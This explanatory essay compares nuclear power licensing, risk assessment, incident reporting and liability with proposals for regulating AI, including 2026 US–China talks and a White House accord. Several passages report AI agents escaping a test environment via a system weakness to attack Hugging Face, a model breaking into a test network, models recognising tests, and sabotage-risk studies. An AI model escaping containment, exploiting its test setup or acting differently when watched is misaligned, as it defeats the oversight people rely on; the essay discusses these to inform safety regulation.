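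The incident channel is more like the 1963 hotline than the NPT. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. By Chan's standard, the two governments might not have needed to discuss the Hugging Face incident.

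Even reporting an accident requires some trust, because a government that explains how an AI agent escaped may also reveal what the agent can do. According to Hatz, Ding studied American nuclear safety co-operation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical co-operation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

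Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. A treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition. Washington had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting, which may have strengthened Chinese suspicions that American AI safety proposals are also meant to preserve an American lead.

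The most specific promise concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new promise is known from Bessent's remarks to CNBC, and it would be very hard to verify, because a software update could remove the human from the decision without visibly changing the weapon.

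Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even those results depend on domestic law. Triolo pointed out that each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on which ones to tell each other about. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) likewise argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

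## Licensing reactors and licensing AI models

A government can regulate AI at home without a treaty. The closest nuclear precedent is the licensing of power stations, which aims to prevent accidents. Licensing depends mainly on whether an applicant can show, before a plant starts operating, that it will be safe. It doesn't depend on uranium being scarce, on secrecy or on the consent of rivals.

### How a reactor gets its licence

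An American company that wants to build a reactor sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a long safety analysis describing the site, the design and the accidents that the plant has to withstand. The commission's engineers question the applicant, a committee of outside experts gives its opinion, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Traditionally, the company needs a permit to build and a separate licence to operate. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together, but it must still pass inspections and tests before it loads any fuel. The licence also limits how the plant may run, for example by requiring certain pumps and generators to be in working order.

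For decades, nobody put a number on the remaining risk. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, early regulators assumed pessimistic versions of certain accidents and required several layers of protection against them. A method for calculating the risk became available in 1975. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly.

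The NRC settled on its goals in 1986. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. Those kill roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year:

Highest acceptable risk = 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

A similar goal covers cancer deaths within ten miles. Both goals depend on where people live, so the NRC also uses a benchmark for the plant alone, under which severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

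The commission uses these numbers to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. In 1990 it decided that such estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and it later told its staff to call the numbers "goals" and not limits. But people who want similar rules for AI sometimes treat them as conditions of a licence. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), for example, write in *Affirmative safety* that reactor designs must meet the core-damage figure. The commission presumes that a plant that follows its regulations is safe, so American reactor licences rest largely on detailed engineering rules, which AI mostly lacks.

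### Counting the ways a reactor can fail

Engineers estimate the chance of core damage through probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace the failures that could follow, and multiply the probabilities along each path. A power cut is a good example. Fuel needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down, and the cooling systems often need electricity, so plants have emergency diesel generators. Suppose that a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, that each of its two generators fails 2 per cent of the time, and that in one case out of ten nobody restores power before the core overheats. These rates are invented but plausible:

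Core damage from this cause = 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.2 in a million a year

This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood or bad fuel disables both in just 0.2 per cent of power cuts, the result rises to about 7.2 in a million, six times as much. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the generators. Analysts add up the results for a great many such failure paths to get the figure for a whole plant.

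The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had severe meltdowns, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is roughly one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the NRC's benchmark, though only one of the five reactors was American.

The NRC's advisers warned in 1987 that risk assessments suffer from uncertain data, imperfect understanding of the physics and inevitable gaps. The commission also left sabotage and theft out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Instead, it requires plants to have guards and barriers that can defeat a specified kind of attacking force, and it tests them with mock attacks. A similar omission would matter more for AI, because many of the harms people fear from it involve deliberate misuse.

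### Can a developer prove that a model is safe?

Wasil and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to show a regulator, before they build or deploy a system, that its risks stay below set thresholds. Their examples include a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI escapes human control and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. They do not specify whether the thresholds apply per year or per model, whereas the NRC's benchmark is for one reactor over one year. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model and companies released 200 models a year, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 500 a year.

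Developers would support their case with evidence about a model's answers, its internal workings and its training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one proposed test, a developer examines 100 models that give identical answers and has to tell from their internal workings alone which ones follow instructions only when they appear to be observed. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

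*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) states more bluntly that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", and treats this as a reason to prohibit dangerous projects until someone finds out how. An opponent can answer that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that supporters should defend it as one.

Developers can measure some failure rates more easily than reactor engineers can, because testing a model is cheap. If a model passes n independent tests without a harmful answer, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that:

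Failure rate < 3 ÷ n

If a model gave no harmful answers in 300,000 tests, that would support a claim that it gives them to fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. Even at that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day could give 1,000 harmful answers daily. The claim covers only requests like those in the tests, and attackers look for requests that nobody has tried. Wasil and colleagues also cite evidence that models can sometimes recognise a test.

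AI developers are much further than reactor engineers from being able to list the ways their systems can cause an accident. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they organised themselves on their own message board and then exploited a weakness in the test system to reach the internet. Probably nobody had listed this sequence in advance. Reactor engineers also have more time to improve their list, because reactor designs stay in use for decades, while developers replace AI models within months.

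AI companies have moved towards what British nuclear regulators call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest argument is that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. OpenAI can hardly make that argument about hacking for GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, so the company has to show that its safeguards work.

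Anthropic tried a broader argument in October 2025, when it published a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible, and the research group METR reviewed its reasoning. The report's conclusion doesn't include a probability like the NRC's, and neither do most companies' safety rules. Developers commonly name abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that more work was needed to tell whether this keeps risk acceptable. For deliberate misuse, regulators could borrow the NRC's approach to sabotage by specifying an attacker's skills and resources and testing whether the safeguards would stop such an attacker.

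Gibbons sees a more basic obstacle in how AI companies earn money. The American military keeps nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", while AI companies depend on distributing their models quickly and widely. She compares AI with weapons, but power stations are a closer match. A utility sells electricity to millions of customers and keeps the reactor, much as a company can sell a model's answers and keep the weights. Publishing the weights is more like giving every customer a reactor, and no licence condition could then ensure that they all run it safely. Gibbons wants companies to contain their tests better and perhaps delay their most capable models. She also wants binding rules for all of them, because company heads with no democratic mandate now decide what to release.

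### Learning from accidents and paying for them

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, because nobody had passed the lesson on to them.

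American operators now have to report specified events to the NRC within hours. Members of Congress have proposed weaker duties for AI developers:

| Rule | Deadline | What developers or operators report |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rules | 1 to 8 hours by telephone, then usually a written report within 60 days | Emergencies, certain shutdowns and failures of safety systems |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | 7 days | Attempts to evade oversight, stolen weights and dangerous abilities |
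| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | Certain incidents outside structured tests, in systems offered to customers |

The AI Incident Reporting Act, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, covers warning signs as well as harm, as the NRC's rules do. The AI Kill Switch Act would miss some of the most useful warnings. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In Hatz's review, Ortega advises developers to decide in advance which events they will report.

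The nuclear industry also began to police itself after Three Mile Island. Before the end of 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives see their rivals' results, and insurers take the grades into account. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies are similarly "hostages of one another" and could learn from this arrangement.

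AI companies could easily copy the institute's visits, but the pressure behind them would be harder to reproduce. Utilities feared that another meltdown anywhere would close all their plants. After an accident at one AI company, its customers may move to a competitor, and foreign developers might never join such a scheme. The institute also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the NRC shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

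Liability gives nuclear companies another reason to care about each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator's insurance pays for damage to the public even if a supplier was at fault. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest.

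A nuclear accident can cause more damage than the operator can pay for. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant would cost well over $100 billion. Japanese law doesn't cap an operator's liability, but the plant's owner couldn't have paid this by itself, and it survived only with state support. Removing a liability cap therefore doesn't guarantee that victims will be compensated.

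Trout, also covered in Hatz's review, examines nuclear liability as a model for AI catastrophes. The scheme needs someone to sue and an insurer able to set a price. Victims could sue a company that runs a model on its own servers, but after an attack with a downloaded model, the only person clearly responsible may be a criminal with no money. Insurers would have trouble setting a price because they have no record of large AI accidents. They had little record of reactor accidents in 1957 either, which is partly why Congress capped the industry's liability and had the government cover part of the damage.

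### Did licensing make nuclear power expensive?

Opponents of licensing say nuclear power shows that regulators who are blamed for accidents but not for unbuilt power stations keep adding requirements until companies stop building. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes this argument. According to POWER magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, the order says that 133 reactors were authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two new reactors approved since then have entered service. It also says the NRC's hourly fees reward slow reviews.

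Too much caution can cause deaths as well as cost money. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. The committee's goal for nuclear power was fewer than two deaths from cancer for the same amount of electricity. If strict rules led a utility to burn coal instead of using nuclear power, they probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

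American reactors became more expensive. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their builders' estimates, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times the estimates, according to 2008 figures from the Congressional Budget Office. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Regulators often issued new rules during construction, especially after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and the accident at Three Mile Island, so builders had to redo finished work.

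Regulation was only one cause. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT studied five decades of American reactor construction and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules only partly explained the growing cost of containment buildings. But some of the extra supervision was a response to regulation, so nobody can neatly separate the costs of regulation from the others.

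The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, show how the causes combine. The NRC took about four years to license them, and building them took more than a decade. The cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The builders had started with an incomplete design, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation also contributed, because a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes forced Westinghouse to redesign part of the building.

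South Korea built reactors more cheaply by repeating similar designs, which suggests that stable requirements matter as much as lenient ones. But in 2012, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

The main drawback of licensing an AI model would be delay, since nobody would have to tear out concrete to comply. Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year on most measures, so after an 18-month review a model would probably be worse than one that anybody could download. Customers might then choose the unapproved model, much as utilities chose coal over nuclear power. An AI regulator would have to decide within weeks and avoid changing its requirements during a review.

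The NRC is making its licensing faster and more flexible. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) describes rules that let designers of new reactor types choose how to show that they meet safety standards, instead of following requirements written for older designs. This suits a changing technology, but it relies more on the applicant's analysis, which is the part AI developers find hardest.

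Checking that analysis also takes experienced officials. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than usual and that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced. A new AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying companies.

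### Auditors or approval

The United States had no general licensing system for AI models in early December 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

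On 3 December the companies agreed to appoint the internal teams and external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have an agreed standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are supposed to develop standards together, but for now two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

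Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks self-policing will fail because companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. His MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a full licensing regime but think it would largely formalise what the administration already does. Two rival proposals in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

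A utility needs a licence before it starts a reactor, which is when the danger begins. An AI model can be dangerous while its developer is still testing it, so a licence required only for release could come too late. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during such testing.
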